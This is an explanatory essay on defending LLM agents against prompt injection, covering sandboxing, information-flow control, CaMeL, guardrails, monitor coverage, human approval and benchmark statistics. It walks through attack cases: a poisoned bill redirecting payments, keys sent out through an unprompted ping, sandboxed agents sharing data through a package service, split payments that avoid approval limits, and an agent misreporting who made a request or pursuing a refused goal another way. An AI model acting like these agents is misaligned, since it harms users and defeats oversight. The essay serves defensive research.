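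A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an agent, these include the operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the reference monitor, which allows or rejects each action according to the policy, but not the model. The monitor must check every action before it takes effect, and attackers must be unable to alter the monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition from classic security engineering, that the monitor must be small enough to verify.

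In the bill example, the monitor sits between the model and the bank's tool. The model reads the false line and writes a payment call with the attacker's account number. The monitor compares the number with the user's approved payees and blocks the call. The monitor doesn't read the bill, so more persuasive wording wouldn't help the attacker.

A model offers no comparable assurance, because no specification states what it will do after reading a given text. An attacker who fails at first can succeed by trying again, whereas a fixed rule produces the same result every time. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

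According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, explicit policies have three further advantages. People can see which rule led to a refusal. They can check the policy against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. And if they narrow the set of permitted actions, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcement works. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, as the side effects measured with CrossRiskEval showed.

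The evidence offered for this position is an analysis of 11 real attacks on agent products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. All 11 involved an information flow that a secure system should have stopped, and six involved excessive permissions. But the researchers explained the attacks afterwards and did not rebuild the products to test whether the attacks would fail. They also acknowledge that a perfectly enforced policy may not express what the user wanted.

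### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. An agent that pays regular bills needs to read one folder and pay existing suppliers, but not to pay anyone new. These limits block the false payment, which would succeed if the agent had a general permission to make payments, because the attack would then use the same permission as the honest task.

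Someone therefore has to know in advance what the task requires. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once because its functions are fixed, but an agent's tasks change with every request and sometimes partway through one.

Sandboxing runs the agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files, programs and the network. If the line in the bill told the agent to upload the user's documents to an unknown website, a sandbox that blocked access to that site would prevent the upload. It wouldn't stop the false payment, because the agent needs access to the bank. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about email, where an agent allowed to send messages can include private data in a message that looks plausible.

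One wrong entry in the configuration can defeat a sandbox or permission system. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker.

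The Hugging Face incident involved a similar gap. OpenAI's sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the agents shared a service for downloading software packages. That service could make outside requests for them, and they could use it to share data with one another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to check every route rather than proof that containment can't work. That distinction is fair, but a more capable agent will find more of the routes its developers missed.

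Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from or who may see it. The software carries these labels along as it copies and combines data, and blocks flows that its rules forbid. Some rules keep private data from reaching outsiders, and others keep untrusted data from determining a consequential action.

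The bill comes from outside, so it gets an untrusted label, and so does any account number the agent copies from it. A rule against using untrusted data to choose a payee then blocks the attack. But the supplier's real account number is in the same file with the same label, so the rule blocks the legitimate payment too. The agent could take the number from a trusted record instead, or someone with authority could approve using the untrusted number, which security researchers call endorsement. The safety of the user's money then depends on whether that record or decision is correct.

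Labels also become less precise when data passes through a language model. Any part of the prompt can affect the output, so the only safe assumption is that the output carries every label from the input. After the agent reads a few emails and web pages, everything it writes counts as both private and untrusted, and the labels no longer distinguish dangerous actions from normal ones.

The first label can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that these schemes usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the user pastes in a supplier's email, any attacker's text in it is labelled trusted too. The deployed version of one system, FIDES, also treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

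Some "labels" are only warnings that the model reads and software doesn't enforce. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested a warning that told agents to inspect a tool's code before using it and to refuse if they couldn't. The warning reduced the share of runs in which agents failed to refuse a malicious tool from 90.6% to 9.4%, but the share rose to 61.7% when a planted memory also claimed that the user had approved the tool. Han concludes that such warnings can't replace permissions or sandboxing.

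### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025, combines information-flow control with a strict division of work. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a payment would go through these steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the bill, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the bill, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
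2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A separate, quarantined model reads the bill and extracts the two values. It can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its source and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

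An injected line can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before either model processed the bill. It can still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number. Separating the plan from the data doesn't prevent this, so the tags and policy have to. If the policy lets a bill supply the payee, the attacker gets paid even though every part of CaMeL works as designed.

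According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The seven-point drop in task completion is modest, but the drop was far larger on Zhang and colleagues' altered tasks, where CaMeL's very low attack success rate partly reflects work the agents didn't do.

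CaMeL's designers demonstrated that it leaves side channels open. A program's decisions can reveal information even when no labelled value leaves. For example, if a program opens a supplier's web page only when the user's balance is above $10,000, the visit reveals that the balance is above that amount, although the supplier receives no account data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python has features, such as errors that change which step runs next, that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

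### Rules checked before each action

Many useful rules are much simpler than CaMeL. Hong and colleagues studied symbolic guardrails, which are rules written in ordinary code that reject forbidden tool calls. A guardrail for the bill-paying agent could require a payee on an approved list and an amount under a limit.

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) for three agents: an airline and customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures such as checking a tool's inputs or forcing a confirmation. The 33 that code could not enforce concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. Language models wrote the medical requirements, so these proportions may differ in real companies.

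The researchers then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt in both cases.

| Test and model | Tasks with a rule violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
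| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The violation rate reached 78% when the manipulated medical agent could only make general-purpose web requests instead of using specific tools. With guardrails, the rate was zero in every test because the guardrails reject exactly the calls that the test counts as violations, so this result is not evidence that the rules are right or complete. The researchers left out ten enforceable rules for the medical agent because they lacked the necessary expertise, for example about dosage units, so an agent could obey every rule they wrote and still order the wrong dose.

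The utility results are more informative. Guardrails did not reduce task completion in any test, and the in-car and medical agents completed more tasks with guardrails than with the same tools alone, a statistically significant difference in both cases. GPT-5 completed only one more airline task out of 50. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a guardrail rejects an action, the agent reads the error message, learns which rule it broke and tries a permitted alternative. All three agents had narrow jobs, so a general-purpose agent might not do as well.

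Progent applies similar rules to a wider range of agents. A deterministic program checks the name and inputs of each tool call against a policy, but a language model can write that policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against relying on such policies without verifying them, because a strict monitor will enforce a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also held against an attack written with knowledge of the defence, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack was a single hand-written template, and probably a weak one, since it did worse than the ordinary attacks. The researchers call the test a single small data point.

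The altered-task experiment also showed how an attacker can succeed without breaking the rules. Progent barely reduced the success of attacks that used false facts. An attack that only changes the amount of a refund uses a permitted tool for its normal purpose, so a rule catches the attack only if the rule specifies the right amount.

### Which actions reach the check?

A correct rule doesn't help if an action never reaches the monitor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measured this coverage by listing 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the web, opening a network connection directly or leaving a program running in the background. It then worked out which paths are checked by each of eight designs, seven with controls in different places and one with none.

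| Where the control sits | Paths always checked, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tools | 1 | Contents of the tool request |
| Gateway for web-based and local tools | 3 | Contents of the tool request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

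Five paths bypass every design except the kernel's, so combining the others would still leave those paths open. Most of the deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage.

These counts come from analysis. To test them, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions through real controls, without a language model choosing the actions. They then compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Together, the harness's permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials.

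A kernel control called ActPlane did almost the reverse, checking seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Its position in the kernel would have allowed it to check far more, but it had not been set up to watch the tool calls. Each arrangement checked seven of the 15 actions, and together they would have covered 14.

The bill example also shows a trade-off between how many actions a control covers and how much detail it gets about each one. A gateway can read the account number in a call to the bank's tool, but the payment bypasses the gateway if the injected line gets the agent to write a script that contacts the bank directly. A kernel control could detect the script's connection to the bank, but not who is being paid.

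guardscope measures only whether a control sees an action, not whether it makes the right decision. Toyoda and colleagues count the test by Narisetty and colleagues as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. Narisetty and colleagues credit Progent's designers with earlier adaptive attacks on the model that updates its policies, so theirs may be only the first independent one. Either way, the monitors have faced far less adaptive testing than the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

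### Harm from permitted actions

A monitor can see every action, apply every rule correctly and still let an attack through. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker split one payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack worked every time when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one. If the bill-paying agent may send up to $500 without approval and has no limit on the total, ten payments can move $5,000.

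Chu describes this as harm from a combination of authorised actions. A limit on the total stops the split payment, but the monitor must then keep a record of earlier actions. Other combinations are harder to anticipate. Reading a customer list and emailing a supplier may both be routine, but emailing the list to the supplier is a data leak. An information-flow rule could catch that leak if the list still has the right label when the agent writes the email.

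The same study found that an attack succeeded when the agent claimed a user had asked it to save something in memory. The policy did not require approval for user requests, and it relied on the agent to report who had made the request. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of events puts the model back into the trusted computing base.

### How much do human approvers catch?

Human approval covers cases that no rule anticipated. Before paying the poisoned bill, the harness could show the user the amount and the account number and wait for her consent. This works if she notices that the number isn't her supplier's. If the prompt is only "Pay supplier's December bill?", she can't see that the account number is wrong.

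*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Anthropic has published the most direct measurements of human approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that many requests were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The share of dangerous requests they reject would be a better measure of how well they review.

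In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people rejected dangerous payments at the same rates, human approval would reduce the invented agent's ASR from 40% to about 33% early in a session, but only to 38% after 50 or more prompts.

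The study may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers would. Anthropic also used the result to promote an alternative, a classifier that reviews commands automatically. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Human reviewers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, although people might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts.

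The classifier appears to reduce risk, but it isn't the small, verifiable component that the systems argument requires. In tests with the AI safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Frequent prompts can also lead users to remove the protection. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to let any code run. Repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust, according to interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One developer refused several requests, but the agent pursued the same goal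 another way.

Having users write permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), user-written policies blocked fewer unwanted actions than ordinary human approval did. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under those policies, users had approved 133. Many of their rules required the agent to ask the user, so the same person still made the decision.

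A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts by letting harmless actions run without one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction, but notes that this is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Reducing prompts helps most when the remaining ones concern decisions that a person can understand and where a mistake would cause serious harm.

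These defences can support one another, but Ling and colleagues describe current ones as "weakly compositional", so developers can't assume that each defence will still protect as well when combined with others. The table lists what each defence depends on and how a tester could try to make that dependency fail.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it now relies on | How to test that reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
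| Least privilege | Payments to anyone outside the agent's permissions | Permissions that match the task | Remove permissions that ordinary tasks don't use, then attempt forbidden actions |
| Sandboxing | Uploads to blocked sites and access to blocked files | A correct configuration with no forgotten exit | Plant a harmless secret and try to send it out through every allowed command and shared service |
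| Information-flow control | Private data reaching outsiders, or untrusted data choosing a payee | Correct labels, and safe exceptions to the rules | Remove or forge labels, and paste outside text into the user's request |
| CaMeL | Injected text adding steps to the plan | The interpreter, the tags and the policy | Change a value without adding an instruction, and try to infer secrets from the program's decisions |
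| Formal rules | Any checked call that breaks a rule | Complete rules and a monitor that sees every action | Split one payment into many, change values within the limits, and attempt the same action by another path |
| Human approval | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Clear prompts and the approver's attention | Insert known dangerous requests early and late in long sessions |

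## What must a benchmark do to show that total risk fell?

A benchmark must compare the same agent with and without the defence, on every route an attacker could realistically use, and let an attacker choose among those routes. It must also count the work, time and human effort the defence requires. Most published tests do much less. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released code or data, and only seven tested a defence. That count covers only the studies they selected and doesn't assess the quality of the seven tests.

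*RATION* (2026), for example, presents a defence that limits an agent's actions according to their measured risk, and reports attack success and utility on four benchmarks: DTap, AgentDyn, AgentDojo and ASB. Low attack success rates on four benchmarks are better evidence than a low rate on one, but they can't be added up to measure total risk, because the benchmarks use different attackers, tasks and definitions of success.

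### State the claim first

"This defence reduces prompt injection" is too vague to test. For the bill-paying agent, a testable claim would be that an outsider who gets three attempts, through any of four channels, is less likely to obtain money when the defence is on, and that the agent still completes at least 95% as many legitimate tasks as it does without the defence. The tester should write this claim down before seeing the results. With many channels and several measures, at least one number will usually improve by chance, and a tester who chooses the claim afterwards can base it on that number.

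*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates can be compared. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. The two underlying probabilities must be comparable, and each measured rate must estimate its own probability accurately. A trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Testers of AI systems make the same mistake when they compare the success rate of single attempts with how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

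They define a threat model by the criteria for success, the attacker's resources and information, and a probability distribution over the attacker's goals. Most benchmarks lack this distribution. A claim about total risk also needs the shares and losses from the expected-loss formula, or a range if the tester doesn't know them.

The second condition can fail if the defence changes how easily the judge detects successful attacks. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed with or without the defence, but the judge misses 10% of successes without it and 30% with it. The measured success rate then falls from 18% to 14% only because the judge misses more successes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends judging success from evidence such as changed files and network records, and having people check 10–20% of the automatic labels.

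### Run the same agent with and without the defence

The model, harness, tools, permissions, tasks and starting memory should be identical with and without the defence. Otherwise, a fall in attack success could come from a newer model or a harness that reads fewer files. AgentCanary makes this comparison fairly easy because it installs a defence as a plug-in and leaves the tasks, environment and scoring unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues used it to test three runtime defences: ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so testers should also alternate between runs with and without the defence instead of finishing one set before starting the other.

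Attacks on the undefended agent must succeed often enough for a reduction to show. This is partly why *RATION* used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. Attacks on the other channels must also fail often enough for a rise to show.

### Test the routes that the defence ignores

Testers should also try to get past a defence against malicious emails through memory, documents and add-on skills, and look for several kinds of harm through each channel. AgentCanary's grid of five entry channels and seven harms is a useful starting point. Li, Wang and colleagues don't claim that all 35 combinations are equally common or feasible, so testers can leave some out if they give a reason for each.

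Contaminated memory and poisoned skills appear on both sides of the grid. If an attacker's email leads an agent to save a false rule, that rule is a harm, and in the next session it is also a channel through which the attacker can cause another harm. A test that checks only the bank balance at the end of the first session would miss both the harm and the channel.

Relocated risk is most likely to go unnoticed where testing is most limited. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), researchers have least often attacked and benchmarked agents' memory, agents' reviews of their own work, and messages between agents.

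Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, and a tester should record all of them:

- model compromise, where the attack changes what the model writes;
- agent compromise, where it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action;
- system impact, where it causes a verified harmful change, such as a payment.

The gap between the first two levels and the third can show how much the agent's security depends on safeguards outside the model.

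### Let an attacker choose the channel

A test with fixed attacks can show amplification but not substitution, so a second test should give attackers a budget and let them choose where to use it.

Attackers must have the same budget with and without the defence, and it should cover money and information as well as the number of attempts. A malicious skill is much harder to plant than a poisoned email, so if each counts as one attempt, the test will exaggerate how readily attackers would switch to skills. The attackers should practise on one set of tasks and make their final attempts on another, so that their success doesn't depend on quirks of the practice tasks.

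The main result is the share of attackers who succeed at least once within the budget. The test also records the channels they chose, which gives a rough estimate of the shares in the expected-loss formula. Real attackers may choose differently, but the estimate is better than assuming that no attacker switches channels.

### Attack the defence itself

A defence adds new parts to the system, and attackers can target them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tests whether the security mechanisms that developers claim for their agents work in practice, and notes that general-purpose benchmarks don't test this.

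For the bill-paying agent, the tester could hide an instruction in text that the monitor reads, make the monitor unavailable, or send the user so many approval requests that she stops reading them. The undefended agent has no monitor, so any loss from these attacks is new, and the tester should add it to the defended agent's total.

### Count what the defence costs

Baek and colleagues want tests of defences to report utility, model calls, delay and human intervention alongside security, and Ling and colleagues call for similar joint reporting. *RATION* suggests asking the user to confirm when an agent's planned action breaks the risk policy. If 5% of 1,000 daily tasks needed confirmation and each confirmation took a minute, the user would spend 50 minutes a day on them. The tester would also have to measure how many harmful actions the user approved.

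Some attacks aim only to waste the owner's money. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure for this, called cost-exploit susceptibility:

CES = expected value of Σ c(aₜ), for t = 1 to T

Here *c*(*a*ₜ) is the price of the agent's action at step *t*, including model calls, computing and storage, while an attacker is trying to run up the bill. The metric would expose a defence that stops theft by checking everything three times but lets an attacker trigger thousands of checks. Time-to-contain, proposed in the same survey, is the time from the start of an incident until a person or an automatic switch stops it. Testers can measure it by starting a harmless incident, such as an endless loop.

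### Repeat the runs

Because agents vary from run to run, a tester should run each case several times. Even with no successes at all, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, as mentioned earlier. The bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent attacks would all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore rules out only rates above about 3/300, or 1%.

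The rule assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials are 30 different emails sent ten times each, and the agent always reacts to a particular email in the same way, the repeats add no information and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Most agents fall between these two extremes. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that separate the difficulty of test items from other sources of variation, but it demonstrated them on 22 language models answering questions, not on agents under attack.

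The tester must also reset the agent's memory and files between trials, or an attack in one trial could affect the next. To let others check the result, the tester should publish the versions of the model, harness, tools and defence; the permissions and starting memory; the settings and random seeds; and a full record of each run.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer adds the email defence described earlier, which removes suspicious text from each message and saves a cleaned summary in the agent's memory. Testers run 300 fixed attacks through each of four channels, with and without the defence, for a total of 2,400 runs. An attack succeeds if the agent pays the attacker. The testers treat the runs as independent.

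| Channel | Successes without defence | Successes with defence | Change, in percentage points | Confidence interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0 of 300 (0%) | −40 | −47.2 to −32.9 | Reduction |
| Shared documents | 90 of 300 (30%) | 114 of 300 (38%) | +8 | −1.7 to +17.4 | Undecided |
| Memory | 60 of 300 (20%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | +15 | +5.9 to +23.8 | Relocation |
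| Skills | 150 of 300 (50%) | 147 of 300 (49%) | −1 | −11.1 to +9.1 | Undecided |

The defence works against email attacks, but memory attacks succeed more often than before, probably because the agent trusts the summaries that the defence saves to memory.

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because the testers made four comparisons. If the defence changed nothing, each comparison using an ordinary interval would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by four, so each interval in the table has a confidence level of 98.75%. Without it, the interval for shared documents would be +0.4 to +15.5, and the testers would have reported a second case of relocation on weak evidence.

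The undecided result for skills does not show that risk there was unchanged, since it is compatible with a rise of nine points. Testers who want to claim that a defence did not raise risk there should say in advance how large a rise they need to exclude, then run enough trials to exclude it. When about half of attacks succeed, narrowing the interval to five points either side takes about 770 trials per condition for one channel, about 1,250 with a correction for four channels, and about 2,030 with a correction for all 35 combinations in AgentCanary's grid. Each extra channel needs its own trials and raises the number needed for every other channel.

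Whether total risk fell depends on what attackers do. If they spread their attempts evenly and every success does the same harm, the average success rate falls from 35% to 30.5% (the 95% interval for the fall is about 1 to 8 points). That would be a real reduction, even though the relocated share, the counterpart of criminology's displacement quotient, is 55%.

But the claim was about attackers who can choose their channel. Suppose the testers also run 300 automated attackers in each condition and give each one three attempts through any channel. Without the defence, 231 (77%) get money at least once, and with it, 222 (74%) do. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.8 points to a rise of 3.9, so the original claim is undecided. If the true fall is three points, the testers would need about 3,200 attackers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The developer might do better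 to stop saving the summaries in memory and test again.

### How current proposals compare

Three proposals from 2026 cover parts of this protocol. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey has the most detailed rules for running and reporting tests. The review by Baek and colleagues is strongest on what a test of a defence should measure. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires in January 2027.

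| Step | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Baek and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the threat model and claim | Partly: conditions and target of each scenario | Yes: attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and the scope of the claim | Partly: the system tested and its boundaries |
| Compare with and without the defence | Partly: each version against an earlier one | Yes, on common tasks | No: grades a finished agent |
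| Test all channels and harms | Yes: equal trials for each channel | Yes, including lasting and multi-agent attacks | Broad list, but testers select from it |
| Let the attacker choose the channel | No | Partly: says whether attackers adapt | Partly: attacks adapt |
| Attack the defence's components | Partly: drills for shutting the agent down | Partly: treats human oversight as a possible weakness | Partly: tests sandboxes, permissions and logs |
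| Measure work, delay, cost and human effort | Partly: cost of attacks and time to contain them | Yes | No |
| Repeat runs and report uncertainty | Yes | Notes that runs vary | No |
| Publish versions and traces | Yes | Yes | Partly: urges caution with full data |

None of the three proposals has attackers choose between channels with and without a defence, which is the step that would detect substitution.

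Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example budget is also too small for the threshold they suggest. Their survey gives 100 trials per channel as an example of a fixed budget, and suggests blocking a new version if unsafe actions rise by more than two percentage points on any channel. But even if no unsafe actions occur in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%, so the test can't confirm that the rate stayed within two points. It would also produce many false alarms. If an unchanged agent has a true rate of 5%, two sets of 100 trials will show a rise of more than two points about 21% of the time. Across the survey's eight types of channel, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 85%. Detecting a real rise from 5% to 7% with 80% probability takes about 2,200 trials per version. The survey does recommend confidence intervals and sample size calculations, which would show a developer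 that 100 trials are too few.

The IETF draft has a more basic problem, because it combines 55 measures into one score. Each measure is the share of test cases that the agent passes. Testers average these within four categories, then average the categories, using weights they can adjust for the type of agent and its use. A gain on one measure can therefore offset a large loss on another.

The draft's example shows how this could happen. An agent called Hermes scored 57.3 out of 100, with 0 for indirect injection and 100 for memory poisoning. With the example's weights, a defence that reversed those two results would raise the total to about 57.9, even though the agent would have lost all its protection against memory poisoning. Its risk grade might still reflect the loss, since the draft also bases grades on whether an agent has serious defects. All 55 measures concern security or compliance,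 so the score also doesn't show how much useful work a defence prevents.

The example compares Hermes with OpenClaw, but the testers used 38 measures for Hermes and 16 for OpenClaw, and weighted the categories differently. OpenClaw's score for the first category is also wrong. It is given as 25, although both measures in that category scored 0. Correcting it to 0 would lower the total from 15.5 to about 9.8. Chen's slides, also titled *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, give a different total, 9.09, and weights that add up to 102%. These are early figures from an unfinished draft, and they are not a sound basis for choosing between the two agents.

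Government guidance covers less of the problem. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on draft voluntary guidance about testing language models. NAAIMES (2026), a best practice document that Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts, excludes red-team testing and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

### Is the full protocol affordable?

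The most practical objection is cost. Covering all 35 combinations in AgentCanary's grid at 2,030 trials per condition would take about 142,000 runs, compared with about 1,540 for a single channel. Adaptive attackers and human approvers would add to the cost, and a developer may have to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

A tester can avoid most of these runs by working in two stages. The first stage runs 100 trials per condition in every combination, or 7,000 runs in total. The second runs about 1,330 new trials per condition in each of the five combinations where risk seems most likely to have risen, or 13,300 runs. Together the stages take about 20,000 runs, a seventh of what the full test needs. The second stage must use new trials because the tester chose the five combinations for their bad results, and some of those results will have been bad luck. A first stage this small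 can easily miss a rise of five points, so the tester can't claim that risk in the other 30 combinations is unchanged.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest another compromise, which is to run a small set of tests for every new version and a few realistic scenarios for each family of attacks. This seems sensible for routine updates, but a company that advertises a defence as reducing total risk should have to do more.

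### Can tests change and still be comparable?

Regularly replacing old tasks with new ones, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend, makes it harder to tell whether an agent has improved. Suppose attacks succeed against a defended agent 10% of the time on the 2026 tests, and against next year's version 30% of the time on the 2027 tests. The increase could mean that the agent got worse or that the new attacks are stronger.

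The tester can find out by running the 2026 agent on the 2027 tests. If its rate is also 30%, the attacks improved and the agent stayed about the same. This requires keeping the old agent running, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the model. A stable core of tasks allows another comparison, but only until developers have trained new models on it. The statistical models in NIST's AI 800-3 can estimate each test item's difficulty, which could help link an old set to a new one if the same AI models have been tested on both.

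The objection is weaker against this protocol's main comparison. To find out whether a defence lowers risk today, a tester runs the agent with and without the defence on the same current tests, and doesn't need last year's score.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also discuss the more radical option of testing agents against real systems in use, as companies do when they pay outsiders to find flaws. Such tests stay up to date, but the tester loses control over the conditions and could damage a working system.

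### Does publishing strong attacks help attackers?

Other researchers can't fully check a result unless the attacks are published, but publishing them gives criminals working tools. Han and colleagues would forbid testers to publish newly discovered attack chains directly, and would allow only simulated attacks without usable malicious code. However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* found that many papers already describe attacks that others could reuse directly, including working prompts and public code.

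A tester can withhold the strongest attacks, as b3's designers and the organisers of the public competition did, but still publish the counts, the attacker's budget, the software versions and the method. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, which would later prove that nobody had swapped the attacks after seeing the results. Records of runs contain the attacks, so the tester needs to edit them before publishing them.

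An independent body could also hold the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a NIST programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme begins with models that process images and text, not with agents. A similar programme for defences would need attackers who adapt as well as secret data. Because the data would be secret, outsiders would have to trust the body that ran the programme.

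### What about channels nobody listed?

No list of channels is complete, and more trials on the listed channels don't bound the risk from unlisted ones, because the 3/*n* bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the trials.

Testers can reduce the problem by checking for harm at the protected asset as well as along each channel. If money leaves the user's account, the balance shows it, whichever route the attacker took. Canaries and a well-isolated test environment can reveal some other unexpected routes. Testers should also reserve part of the budget for attackers who may use any route within the threat model, including unlisted ones, and add whatever those attackers find to the next round of tests.

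These measures make an unpleasant surprise less likely, but no experiment can rule one out. A tester can claim only that total risk fell for the listed assets, against attackers with the stated access and budget. A buyer can compare those attackers with the ones they expect to face, which they can't do with a single attack success rate.
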